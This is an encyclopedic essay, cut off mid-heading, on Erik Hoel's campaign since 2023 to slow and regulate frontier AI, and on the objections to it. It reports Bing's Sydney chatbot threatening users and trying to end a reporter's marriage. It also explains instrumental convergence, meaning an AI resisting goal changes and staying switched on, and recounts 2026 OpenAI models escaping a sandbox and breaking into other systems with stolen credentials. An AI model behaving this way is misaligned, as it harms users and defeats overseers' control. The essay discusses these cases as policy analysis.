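# Erik Hoel's calls to slow, pause or regulate AI, 2023 onward

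## Who Erik Hoel is and what happened in early 2023

Erik Hoel is an American neuroscientist, novelist and essayist. Since February 2023 he has argued in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that the public and governments, not the companies developing it, should decide whether powerful artificial intelligence gets built. He wants to slow the work and defends panic, protest and refusal as fair ways to do so. Since 2024 he has also asked government for specific measures, including a rule on watermarks for AI output.

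Hoel wrote his first essay on the subject in response to Microsoft's release of a chatbot that threatened some of its users. A month later, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Hoel's name appears on an early copy of the list of signatories.

### A consciousness researcher with a newsletter

Hoel earned his doctorate in neuroscience at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Giulio Tononi, who originated Integrated Information Theory. The theory holds, roughly, that a system is conscious to the extent that it forms a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. Hoel belonged to the "theory group" that developed it, as he recalled in The Intrinsic Perspective at the start of 2023. He went on to a postdoctoral position at Columbia University, a visiting position at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Tufts University.

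On his newsletter's introductory page, *The Intrinsic Perspective is a newsletter about "consilience"*, Hoel names the ideas that made his scientific reputation. One is causal emergence, a formal theory of how the large-scale description of a system can capture stronger causal relationships than the description of its smallest parts. Another is the Overfitted Brain Hypothesis, which proposes that dreams evolved to keep brains from overfitting, a problem in machine learning where a network learns its training examples too closely and does badly on anything new. He also had some background in AI research, having co-written a 2020 paper on the causal structure of deep neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

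In 2021 Hoel and Johannes Kleiner published what they called the substitution argument, which is directly relevant to how he interprets chatbots. It holds that for any system that behaves as if it were conscious, one can find a second system that behaves identically and is just as capable, but that the theory of consciousness being tested classes as unconscious. Hoel concluded that intelligence and consciousness are separable, and that a machine can therefore be dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

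Hoel is also a writer. He grew up in his mother's independent bookstore, and in 2021 he published *The Revelations*, a murder mystery novel set among young consciousness researchers. His newsletter had about 2,000 subscribers at the start of 2022 and nearly 20,000 a year later. It already covered AI, and "AI art isn't art" was among its five best-performing posts of 2022.

### Frontier AI, AGI and alignment

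Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The frontier models of early 2023 are far behind those of 2026. Almost everything Hoel wants slowed is frontier work, rather than, for example, software that recognises faces or plans car journeys.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason across most subjects about as well as a person. Hoel uses the term loosely. In *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, published in February 2023, he described AGI as capable of thinking "across a huge range of subjects, much like a human", but added that it could still be duller than a human. By that definition, he could say that AGI had already arrived in early 2023, in what he called an extremely beta form. He uses "superintelligence" to mean something far more intelligent than any human could ever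 be.

In 2017 Hoel argued that general AI would lag far behind specialised AI. He based this on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no single learning system can do equally well at every possible task, and he reasoned that getting better at one thing would always mean getting worse at another. By 2023 he had withdrawn the argument, writing that the theorem rests on assumptions that do not hold in the real world. Simply training networks to predict text had produced systems that beat people at a wide range of tasks, he wrote, and he considered it bad news that this had been so easy.

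Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Hoel accepts that it might succeed one day, but in 2023 he thought it was unwise to rely on it.

### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying at the launch that "a race starts today". Google's management had meanwhile declared a "Code Red" and set up a fast-track review process to release its own AI products sooner.

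Within days users were posting screenshots of strange conversations, in many of which the chatbot went by the name Sydney. Hoel collected examples in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, which takes its title from one of the replies. Sydney insisted on the wrong time of day to one user and added, "You have to obey me, because I am your master". Another user asked whether Sydney would permanently incapacitate a human attacker if that were the only way to stop prompt injection attacks, which slip instructions into a chatbot's input to make it break its rules. Sydney replied that it did not want to answer. Asked for any short story, it wrote one in which Sydney becomes a rogue AI and disappears.

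The New York Times printed the transcript of the best-known exchange on the day Hoel published his essay. In this long chat, Sydney tried to break up the reporter's marriage. According to Hoel, it did so persistently and without prompting.

Apart from the Times transcript, most of Hoel's examples came from a Reddit forum. He admitted in a footnote that some could be hoaxes and that he had no way to check them. He also thought the answers might not replicate, since Microsoft's developers were probably changing the model as complaints came in. He argued that he had enough examples for his point to hold even if one or two were discounted. That seems a fair defence of the general claim that Sydney often behaved erratically, but it is a weaker defence of any single quotation.

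One reader commented under the essay that a model trained on human conversation will produce drama because human conversation is full of it, and that Sydney's replies therefore don't show intention or agency. Hoel's alarm did not depend on Sydney meaning what it wrote. He said Sydney was not a global threat, because it lacked the coherence and intelligence to be one. He was frightened because a large company had connected an unpredictable system to the internet and released it to the public, apparently without knowing what it would do. Sydney started afresh in each new chat window, but it could search the web and find earlier conversations that users had posted, which gave it a crude long-term memory. If companies released a system in this state, he saw no reason to expect them to be more careful with a more intelligent one.

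The essay ends with a Change.org petition that asked Microsoft to unplug Bing. Hoel wrote that he had signed it. That signature is certain, and it is separate from the one on the pause letter.

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

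The signatories' objections were partly about safety and partly about who decides. They described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that their own creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories argued that this point had come. They warned that society could lose information channels free of machine-made propaganda, fulfilling jobs and control of civilisation. "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", they wrote. Hoel had made nearly the same point about corporations in his Bing essay a month before.

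During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outside auditors could enforce. Governments were to start work on a longer list of measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and watermarking, which places a detectable signal in AI output so people can identify it later.

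The Future of Life Institute explained the scope of the pause in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). The pause would not affect products already on the market and would apply only to the few developers able to train something bigger than GPT-4. Because nobody could measure "more powerful" directly, the institute suggested measuring the total computation used in a training run and banning runs above some threshold. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

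The institute conceded that the government measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a pause of the minimum length would have ended before the rules meant to follow it were in place. It replied that a pause would help build the political will for them. Hoel set no such deadline in his February essays. He wanted research slowed and supervised for as long as the danger lasted.

The institute and Hoel also meant different things by AGI. The institute described it as AI that can compete with humanity's best at almost any task and treated it as something still to come. Hoel set a lower bar and thought an early version was already available as a search engine.

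### Who signed, and whether Hoel did

Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also signed. The institute's staff had consulted both while writing the text, but the other signatories had no part in drafting it. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 within two months, but the institute's own count is safer to use.

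*List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an early copy of the list that a blog posted that March, includes Hoel as entry 436: "Erik Hoel, Tufts University, Professor, author, scientist, Forbes 30 Under 30 in science". The description fits him, including the Forbes award, which he mentions on his own page.

A name on that list does not prove that the person signed. Someone leaked the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was briefly listed although he had not signed. The institute wrote on 31 March that it had improved its checks and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not say how many names that covered. The blog's copy also shows signs of haste, with several professors entered twice.

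Hoel very probably signed the letter. His entry is detailed, the letter matched what he had been writing for a month, and he had signed the Bing petition in February. But a prankster could have copied the entry's details from any biography of him, and his February essays can't confirm that he signed because he wrote them before the letter existed. Without confirmation from Hoel himself, "listed as a signatory" is the accurate description.

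Even if we were certain that Hoel signed the letter, we could infer less about his views from that than one might think. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The signatories shared a belief that AI was moving too fast and a wish to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk, but it is enough to show that signing did not imply agreement with the whole text, so Hoel's position has to be established from his essays.

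### What came of it

No laboratory paused in response to the letter, and no government imposed the moratorium. Six months later, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, reported that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of AI. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down, though he acknowledged that nobody could know how fast they would have moved without it.

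In July 2026 staff at AI laboratories supported a weaker form of Hoel's idea, signing a letter that asked for the means to slow development if necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to break into another organisation's systems. Hoel had raised a similar possibility in February 2023, when he asked his readers to imagine a later version of Sydney that "got out".

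### Hoel's essays on AI, 2023 to 2026

These are the essays most relevant to his case. The titles of the newsletter's essays from 2024 onward come from The Intrinsic Perspective's *Sitemap* pages for 2024 and 2025 and Hoel's archive page for 2026.

- February 2023: "I am Bing, and I am evil"
- February 2023: "How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person"
- 2024: "Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI"
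- March 2024: "A.I.-Generated Garbage Is Polluting Our Culture" (The New York Times)
- 2024: "All the existential risk, none of the economic impact. That's a shitty trade"
- 2024: "AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level"
- 2024: "I said no to $20,000 ..." (on the moral stand that writers should take over AI)
- 2025: "Stop speedrunning to a dystopia"
- 2025: "The executive order Trump should sign: AI watermarks"
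- 2025: "Welcome to the semantic apocalypse"
- 2025: "Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious"
- 5 June 2026: "Don't dethrone consciousness!"
- 15 September 2026: "Humanity's Flight 93 Moment"
- 12 November 2026: "Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI"

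## Why he wanted AI slowed, and the objections

Hoel made most of his case for slowing AI in the two essays of February 2023. The first, "I am Bing, and I am evil", published in The Intrinsic Perspective, begins with the atom bomb. Hoel wrote that people had no reason to worry about the species as a whole until the twentieth century, since history had been about nations and peoples fighting one another. He counted nuclear weapons as the first threat to the species, climate change as the second, and artificial general intelligence as the third.

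Hoel used nuclear weapons and climate change as precedents. The United States dropped two nuclear bombs in 1945, no country has used one in war since, and only nine countries have them. On climate, he cited a projection in a 2020 *Nature* article of about 3°C of warming by 2100 if governments kept to their targets. He graded humanity's work on both problems as only "solid Ds", but a D is a passing grade, and he took the record as evidence that collective action can keep a threat to everyone survivable.

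In his second essay, Hoel added that society restrains energy use even though the incentives to produce energy are stronger than those to build AI. A computer security professional disagreed in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, writing that American cities had electricity by about 1920 but energy conservation barely entered public life until the oil embargo of 1973. If AI followed that timetable, the limits would arrive decades after the systems Hoel feared.

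### Rivals to the species

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. An AI that could rewrite its own code would become more capable each time it did so, until nobody could control it. Hoel thought this possible but did not base his case on it, and wrote that he was not fully confident in any such thought experiment. It reminded him of early fears that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, or that melting permafrost would set off a feedback loop and turn Earth into Venus. People could be right about the danger even if they were wrong about the feedback loop.

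That is a good reason not to wait for proof, but the details do affect his remedy. One reader commented on The Intrinsic Perspective that the world managed to contain nuclear weapons only because the atmosphere did not catch fire. Muddling through with AI is likewise possible only if it does not turn very quickly into a rogue superintelligence. Collective action takes years, so the amount of warning people get matters a great deal.

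Hoel's own argument starts from prehistory. By his count, nine human species existed 300,000 years ago, and only ours is left. He thought our ancestors almost certainly killed the others and dismissed scholarly doubts about this as quibbling, though he then allowed that Homo sapiens may just have hunted better while the rest dwindled. Either account fits his argument that some small advantage decided which species survived, even among relatives who shared over 99 per cent of our DNA. AI systems would share none of it. He compared a company that builds such a rival for profit to a tribe of Neanderthals who invite Homo sapiens to the campfire and look forward to better hunting.

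His political conclusion is that "corporations don't get to decide if we have competitors as a species". He thought the public and the government should decide, after long debate and with plenty of red tape. In a footnote he compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a few months earlier. Hoel thought both men were betting on expected value, accepting a chance of ruin for a very large gain. Bankman-Fried's customers lost their savings when his bet failed, and Hoel wrote that everyone would die if Altman's did.

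This argument is the strongest part of the essay because it doesn't depend on a particular estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one per cent can still object to a few executives taking that risk for everybody. But it doesn't settle which public should decide. American voters cannot bind a laboratory in another country, and the danger as Hoel describes it falls on people everywhere.

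He predicted in his second essay that the public would probably support regulation. Later polling supports this, at least for the most extreme systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported in 2025 that about two in three US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proved safe and controllable. The poll accompanied a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball replied that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work.

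### What the second essay added

A week after the Bing essay, Hoel published "How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person" in The Intrinsic Perspective, a list of common objections with his replies. He answered people who called chatbots mere autocomplete by arguing that we can infer little about what a system can do from the goal it is trained on. Some prominent neuroscientists hold that the brain works to minimise surprise. He thought people who made the autocomplete argument were making the same mistake as aliens who found a human brain and concluded that a surprise-minimiser could not be dangerous. Likewise, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most of what people do all day has little to do with that.

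He also explained why a machine might resist control without any malice. Whatever goal a superintelligent system is given, the most likely reason it would fail to achieve it is that its user later changes the goal, so preventing that change would help it succeed. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining power.

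Hoel's second analogy compares people living with AI to wild animals living beside humans, who may build a parking lot over them at any moment for reasons the animals will never know. He used it again when Russ Roberts interviewed him for EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), released on 3 April, less than a week after the pause letter became news. Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) sums up the fear as AI treating people the way people treat wild deer, with no particular malice and little regard for any individual. This analogy requires only indifference and a large difference in power, whereas the Neanderthal one requires two species that want the same land and food.

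The second essay also contains the plan that the first one lacked. Hoel wanted social, legal and governmental pressure on companies such as Google and Microsoft to slow their research into AGI. He proposed laws making companies liable for what their AI produces, which would make a product that often invents facts much less profitable. He suggested that wealthy people worried about AI could pay for a lawsuit on the question and take it to the Supreme Court. He took encouragement from Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had suggested in a hearing that AI-generated text falls outside Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what others post. Hoel read this as a settled opinion, but Gorsuch then said "Let's assume that's right", as judges do when testing an argument.

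He compared relying on alignment to relying on carbon capture to deal with climate change. Alignment research had so far "amounted to essentially nothing", he wrote, and it would do more good to lobby for chatbots that could read websites but not write to them. That judgment was too harsh even in 2023, because alignment researchers did much to develop training on human feedback, which he lists elsewhere in the essay among the big companies' advantages.

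The pause letter set a stricter test than either essay. Under that test, nobody should develop powerful systems until there were good grounds for confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and more powerful systems would require more confidence. The letter's precedents also support Hoel's case better than his own do. They include human cloning and changes to the human germline, which societies restrained before a large industry had grown up. Hoel's examples, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, were restrained after they were already widespread.

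### A battleship or an alarm clock

Hoel used "containment" to mean keeping AI research limited and supervised, as nuclear weapons are. He thought it could work because few organisations could afford the research. He drew this reasoning from George Orwell's 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". Orwell had written that an atom bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have returned the world to barbarism, whereas one as hard to make as a battleship would more likely end large wars but leave "a peace that is no peace".

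In early 2023 Hoel compared AI to a battleship because the leading models cost millions of dollars to train, required experts who cost millions more to hire, and brought no immediate return. The administration budget of DeepMind, Google's leading AI subsidiary, had risen 61 per cent in 2021, from £780 million to £1,254 million. In the second essay he added an estimate that ChatGPT cost $600,000 a day to run, or about $219 million a year. He argued that regulators would therefore have a very small target. Because countries have armies and Microsoft has "good snacks and stock options", he thought AI was in some ways easier to control than nuclear weapons.

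These figures measure different things. DeepMind's budget covers a whole company with many projects, so it does not show what one model costs to build. A training bill in the millions is far below the price of a battleship, and many firms could afford it. The $600,000 a day paid for a service with millions of users. As one reader of the Bing essay pointed out, most of the expense is in training, and anyone with the finished parameters (the numbers a model learns) can run a copy on ordinary server hardware. The reader added that this "does not bode well for the nuclear bomb analogy".

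Hoel had warned that an escaped successor to Sydney might begin by copying itself a million times. The ease of copying that frightened him also makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Building a second warhead takes more uranium or plutonium, but copying a model takes only a large enough disk, so a model is hard to contain once it leaks or its maker publishes it.

He foresaw the objection that costs would fall. In a footnote he answered that they seemed to be rising even relative to Moore's law, the trend of computing power getting cheaper, and that regulation would raise them further through output filters and legal risk. The second point is nearly circular, because it relies on regulation to maintain the high costs that are supposed to make regulation possible. Such an arrangement might sustain itself once it existed, but only among companies that obey the regulator.

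Since then, building the best model has remained possible only for a few very rich companies, much as Hoel expected, but matching what the best model could do a year or two earlier has become far cheaper. By late 2026 Chinese companies were giving away open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest of these were only months behind the frontier and far more capable than GPT-4, the ceiling in the pause letter.

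The cost argument therefore supports a more modest policy than Hoel had in mind. A former federal regulator of financial technology, commenting on the Bing essay, suggested that access to the expensive computing clusters used for training would be an excellent place to apply controls. That still holds for frontier models, and such controls could give a government some months to test a new capability and prepare for it. But they would not keep the capability scarce for decades, the way the cost of enriching uranium has helped keep nuclear weapons scarce.

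### Whether a machine wants anything

Several readers thought the rival-species analogy tacitly assumed that AI would share human nature. One who shared Hoel's general concern commented on the second essay that an intelligent thing need not want anything. This reader argued that humans have desires because evolution gave them bodies to keep alive, while a chatbot answers prompts and gets its purposes from its designers and users. Another reader added that AI runs on large, immobile machines that people can switch off or, as a last resort, bomb.

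In reply to a similar comment, Hoel agreed that current systems had no survival instinct and no coherent long-term goals, and described them as intelligent agents that were not yet "in the game of evolution". But he argued that motivation is probably easier to build than high intelligence, because nature produces it far more often. Even bugs, which are not very clever, pursue goals and try to stay alive. Companies had already done much of the hard part, which was building intelligence. He added that a user could even give ChatGPT a temporary motive by asking it to run a game as dungeon master.

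The biological comparison is weaker than it looks. Motivation is common in animals because those without it died out, and nothing comparable has acted on chatbots. Instrumental convergence would give Hoel a better argument, since it does not require a survival instinct. Holden Karnofsky also argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that developers train AI by trial and error, rewarding whatever works, and that this could produce systems that deceive people and have aims nobody chose. He adds that such systems would not have to be superhuman to be dangerous if they could copy themselves until they outnumbered us.

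The objection that AI merely responds to prompts is weaker now. Companies sell systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the OpenAI models that escaped in 2026 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such an episode shows that software can do serious and unexpected damage in the course of a task, but not that the models wanted to survive, so it is closer to the parking lot example than to the Neanderthal one.

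The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI may replace humanity but disputes that this makes it a rival. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he argues that people should think of AI as their descendants. Hoel had met cruder versions of this view in 2023, and he replied that those who welcomed the end of the human race presumably had no children, and that almost no American would have any patience with them. He may be right about how voters would react, but that doesn't answer Hanson. Hoel's comparison of DNA comes closer to an answer, because if we care about who comes after us as kin, a machine is a very distant relation. Hanson would presumably reply that descent can run through culture as well as genes, which would make their disagreement one about values.

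### China and the careless

If America slows down, the lead may pass to China or to whichever company cares least about safety. Hoel gave several answers in the second essay. The Chinese government could not build advanced AI by itself, and Chinese companies mostly copied published techniques, so he thought their chances of making the next breakthroughs "may not be very high". Nor did he think the Communist Party would want an AI it could not control. He recalled a researcher from China telling him that anyone who tried to build a superintelligent AI there would be put "in a hole forever". He also cited Beijing's action against Bitcoin in 2017 as proof that it would shut down a technology that alarmed it. (He misremembered the details: China closed its Bitcoin exchanges that year and banned mining in 2021.)

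The technical half of this reply has not held up, because companies that trail by months can catch up without an original breakthrough if the leader stops for six months. The political half is harder to judge. A government that fears losing control of a technology may restrict it or hurry to master it first, and one conversation with a researcher is not enough to show which it will do. Hoel made a similar argument about the American military, saying it lacked the talent and data to build such systems. His argument does not account for the military buying AI from the companies he wanted to slow.

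Hoel's strongest answer to the race argument comes elsewhere in the essay, when he asked how Altman planned to control something that doubled in intelligence every 18 months. The race argument assumes that the winner will be able to control what it builds. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, coming first is no advantage and the case for hurrying fails. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that the relative power of today's leaders would matter much after an AI had transformed everything. He argues that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no need of prison camps. That argument depends heavily on an assumption about the psychology of an unopposed ruler, and Hoel himself listed the concentration of power among the dangers of a superintelligence that did obey its owner.

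Another objection concerns careless developers at home. One of Hoel's readers, who otherwise admired the essays, argued that legal pressure works on every company but social pressure works only on people who already worry about the risk, so shaming researchers out of the field would remove the cautious ones first. The same reader thought a long halt could backfire. If progress depends mainly on computing power, steady work gives people experience with systems less intelligent than humans before they meet more intelligent ones, while a twenty-year pause might end in a sudden jump from one to the other.

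Both points are objections to a pause by a few willing companies, but they are much weaker against rules that bind everyone. Such rules take preparation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that companies and eventually governments would have to cooperate to pace development, and that they must lay the groundwork before they need it. Hoel's 2023 plan put pressure on American firms but did little to ensure that the rest of the world would follow.

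### What Bing's outbursts were evidence of

Some readers doubted that a rude chatbot revealed anything about dangerous ones. Human writing about AI is full of machines that go mad, so a program that had learned from it and identified itself as an AI could be expected to behave like those machines. One reader suspected Microsoft and OpenAI of tuning the replies to attract attention, but offered no evidence.

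Hoel had already conceded much of this when he said that Sydney was no global threat. He used it as an example of how these systems fail. He compared it with Loab, a disturbing face that turned up in an image generator in 2022 and led to increasingly horrific pictures whenever someone used it as a prompt. No one had known it was there until the public began using the program. A neural network has far more possible behaviours than its developers can check, and he worried that some future AGI would have a hidden behaviour like this that a chance prompt could trigger. That argument doesn't depend on whether the behaviour came from science fiction or somewhere else.

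In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked those calling for a halt whether GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid or because it was too smart. If it was too stupid, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and developers should press on as fast as they can. If it was too smart, the critics should admit it. Aaronson was mainly addressing people who had mocked the technology until just before they declared it a danger to humanity. Hoel was not one of them, and had criticised other sceptics for underestimating it. He thought that stupidity was keeping these systems under control for now, and that making them reliably clever while they stayed unpredictable would remove that protection. His position is consistent, but although the chatbot Sydney was good evidence that companies would release systems they did not understand, it was not evidence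 of how a much more intelligent system would behave.

### Extinction and present harms

When the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and others complained that it dwelt on science fiction and neglected the damage AI was already doing. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* linked the letter to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

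The charge fits Hoel less well than it fits some of the other people on the list. His second essay discusses what he called data pollution. It describes a science fiction magazine that received so many machine-written stories that it had to close to submissions, and compares the magazine to a river downstream of a factory. The liability law he proposed would have helped people defamed or misled by chatbots, whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. But he tended to value such harms for their political use. He called the controversy over chatbots' political opinions "great" because outrage might lead to oversight. Someone who works on those harms for their own sake could fairly dislike being recruited for a different cause.

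On the same podcast that had interviewed Hoel, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people worried about AI had yet to make a convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that was far from certain (Cowen 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). Hoel's essays contain a reply of sorts. He wrote that the only acceptable argument against AI safety was an unshakeable certainty that machines were nowhere near surpassing us, and that even this would only postpone the problem.

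No other policy has to meet that standard. Governments routinely restrict dangerous things without certainty, but they weigh the likely harm against the benefits they would lose, and Hoel barely counted the medicines or economic growth that a slowdown might delay. One of his readers, the parent of a one-year-old, reasoned more carefully than he did. The reader thought the extinction scenarios unlikely, but was not very sure of that and wanted to take very little risk of being wrong. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't answer Cowen's question of how much power to give the state.

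## Panic, protest and refusal as tools against AI companies

Hoel tried to avoid weighing risks and benefits in his first essay against AI, "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". He published it on 30 June 2021, more than a year and a half before the Bing essay, with the subtitle "a proposal to ban AI research by treating it like human-animal hybrids". Few people would want a cost-benefit analysis before forbidding a laboratory to breed a half-human creature, and Hoel wanted them to feel the same way about strong AI, meaning a machine with a general, humanlike mind. He considered strong AI immoral in itself, partly because people could do little with such a machine except keep it as a slave.

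The name comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humans revolt, destroy all thinking machines and ban new ones. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* points out that the rebels feared the technocrats who controlled the machines more than the machines themselves. This fits Hoel's complaint, which is as much about companies as about machines. He later traced the name further back, to an 1872 novel by Samuel Butler about a civilisation that halts dangerous technologies before they can threaten its survival.

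Hoel wanted developers to have to prove that their AI was specialised, could not pass certain general tests and was "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are". The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries quoted that demand in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* and objected that nobody knows how to test for consciousness. He argued that a company could find out what its system could do only by building it, and that if the system turned out to be conscious, someone would have to decide whether to kill it. He also feared losing self-driving cars, which he thought could save at least 135,000 lives a year.

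The point about cars is weak, since Hoel would have allowed specialised AI and driving is a specialised task. The point about testing is serious, because Hoel was asking companies to prove a negative when his own field had no accepted test. In practice that amounts to a ban on all general-purpose AI, though he may not have objected to one.

### The activist of 1970

By February 2023, Hoel was objecting to an actual AI product, and he modeled his response on the climate movement. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he asked readers to imagine someone in 1970 who was fully convinced that climate change was dangerous but could have found excellent reasons to think that nations and companies would never coordinate. Hoel thought that person should have turned to activism rather than give up or wait for a foolproof plan. He wrote that people worried about AI had instead asked the companies nicely, which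 was "about as effective as politely asking Exxon to stop drilling oil". He recommended panic, lobbying and outrage, and thought that plans could follow once people knew more about the technology.

The analogy is good on one point. Nobody in 1970 could have designed the emissions treaties of later decades, and politicians would have had little reason to start on them without public pressure. But a movement without a plan has trouble telling a real concession from an empty one. Hoel seems to have seen the need for a plan, because a week later he published his ideas for liability laws and a lawsuit.

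In October 2022, two young women from the British group Just Stop Oil threw tomato soup over van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, which hung behind glass. Hoel hated the protest, called it a defilement and thought that attacking beloved art probably defeats its own purpose. But he came to understand the women, reasoning that if everybody stays calm, political will fades and governments miss their climate targets. He proposed using the same tactic against AI companies, writing that protesters should throw soup on OpenAI's office doors or all over Microsoft's lobby, and then glue themselves to the floor.

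In a footnote, Hoel ruled out violence, which he called horrific and immoral and said always backfires. His one example of failure was the Weather Underground, the American militants of the 1970s. No one could show from history that violence always backfires, but his moral objection doesn't depend on that claim.

James Poulos, in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, thought the jihad metaphor was dangerous, though he did not mention Hoel. In Herbert's story, the war lasts two generations and leaves Earth a burnt ruin. Poulos argued that people who see a fight as both sacred and existential come to excuse any means of winning it. That is a fair worry about Hoel's essay, which tells readers their children might die from AI-made pathogens and rules out violence only in a footnote. Poulos instead wanted people to choose freely to press the "off" button.

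Hoel's own protest was mild. He signed the Change.org petition to unplug Bing, which Microsoft nevertheless kept running. The petition's argument was that if Microsoft did not turn off an AI this erratic, probably nobody would ever turn one off for any reason. Hoel admitted that the petition might be overblown or tongue-in-cheek, but said all activism looks like that early on, with corny jokes, exaggerations and misunderstandings of the technology.

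### Turning down $20,000

In *I said no to $20,000 because writers must take a moral stand*, Hoel describes an offer he refused in 2024. Someone he liked and respected offered him $20,000 to lead a book club on any book he wanted, which would take a few filming sessions and a little writing. His newsletter income did not quite cover his family's budget, and he immediately thought of Michel de Montaigne, who made the essay popular in the sixteenth century. Then he learned that members would talk to a chatbot version of him, based on a short commentary he would supply. The app would also offer AI rewrites of classics, including Shakespeare, in easier modern English.

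Hoel refused because he thought the product sold the illusion of spending time with him, much like the AI girlfriends that porn stars were already selling. The firm was open about using AI, but he argued that even customers who knew this would be paying to feel a connection with him while talking to "ChatGPT with lipstick on". As an author, he also felt he owed dead authors some respect for how they had chosen to write. He accepted that others might find him prudish. Even if one such deal was a grey area, he wrote, people should ask where it leads. He imagined Taylor Swift selling an AI likeness to teenage girls for $9.99 a month.

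Hoel said that about 95 per cent of the writers who received the offer accepted it, and that only he and the novelist Andre Dubus III declined, without consulting each other. Those figures imply about forty offers, but Hoel did not name the other writers or explain how he knew, so the number is anecdotal. The near-unanimity shocked him because, even if he was wrong, he did not think the question was clear enough for 95 per cent to agree. Some of those who accepted had publicly worried about AI's threat to human art.

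Hoel refused only some uses of AI. He was excited about using it to study whale communication and protein folding and to aim ultrasound at the brain. He thought chatbots could be extremely effective in education, used them himself for early research, and didn't mind people using them for feedback on their writing or help with English as a second language. He opposed clicking "generate draft" and presenting the result as one's own.

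His refusal cost him $20,000 and did nothing to slow frontier AI. Stigma, meaning public disapproval that damages the reputation of people who build, sell or use a technology, needs many people to join in, but nearly all the authors the company asked said yes. Hoel ended the essay by asking readers to pay for subscriptions to human writers, including him. That gives him a commercial interest in the argument, but it also shows how refusal might pay for itself. One reader hoped that people would buy human art the way they buy organic food. The comparison fits in a way the reader may not have intended, because organic farming has survived as a niche without replacing industrial farming.

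Refusal has more effect when it comes from people a company cannot easily replace. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records that Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles against designing AI for weapons. Customers also learned from such episodes, and the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government bars the companies from halting services in response to boycott pressure. Staff protests had not ended that contract by 2024.

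### The case for working with the laboratories

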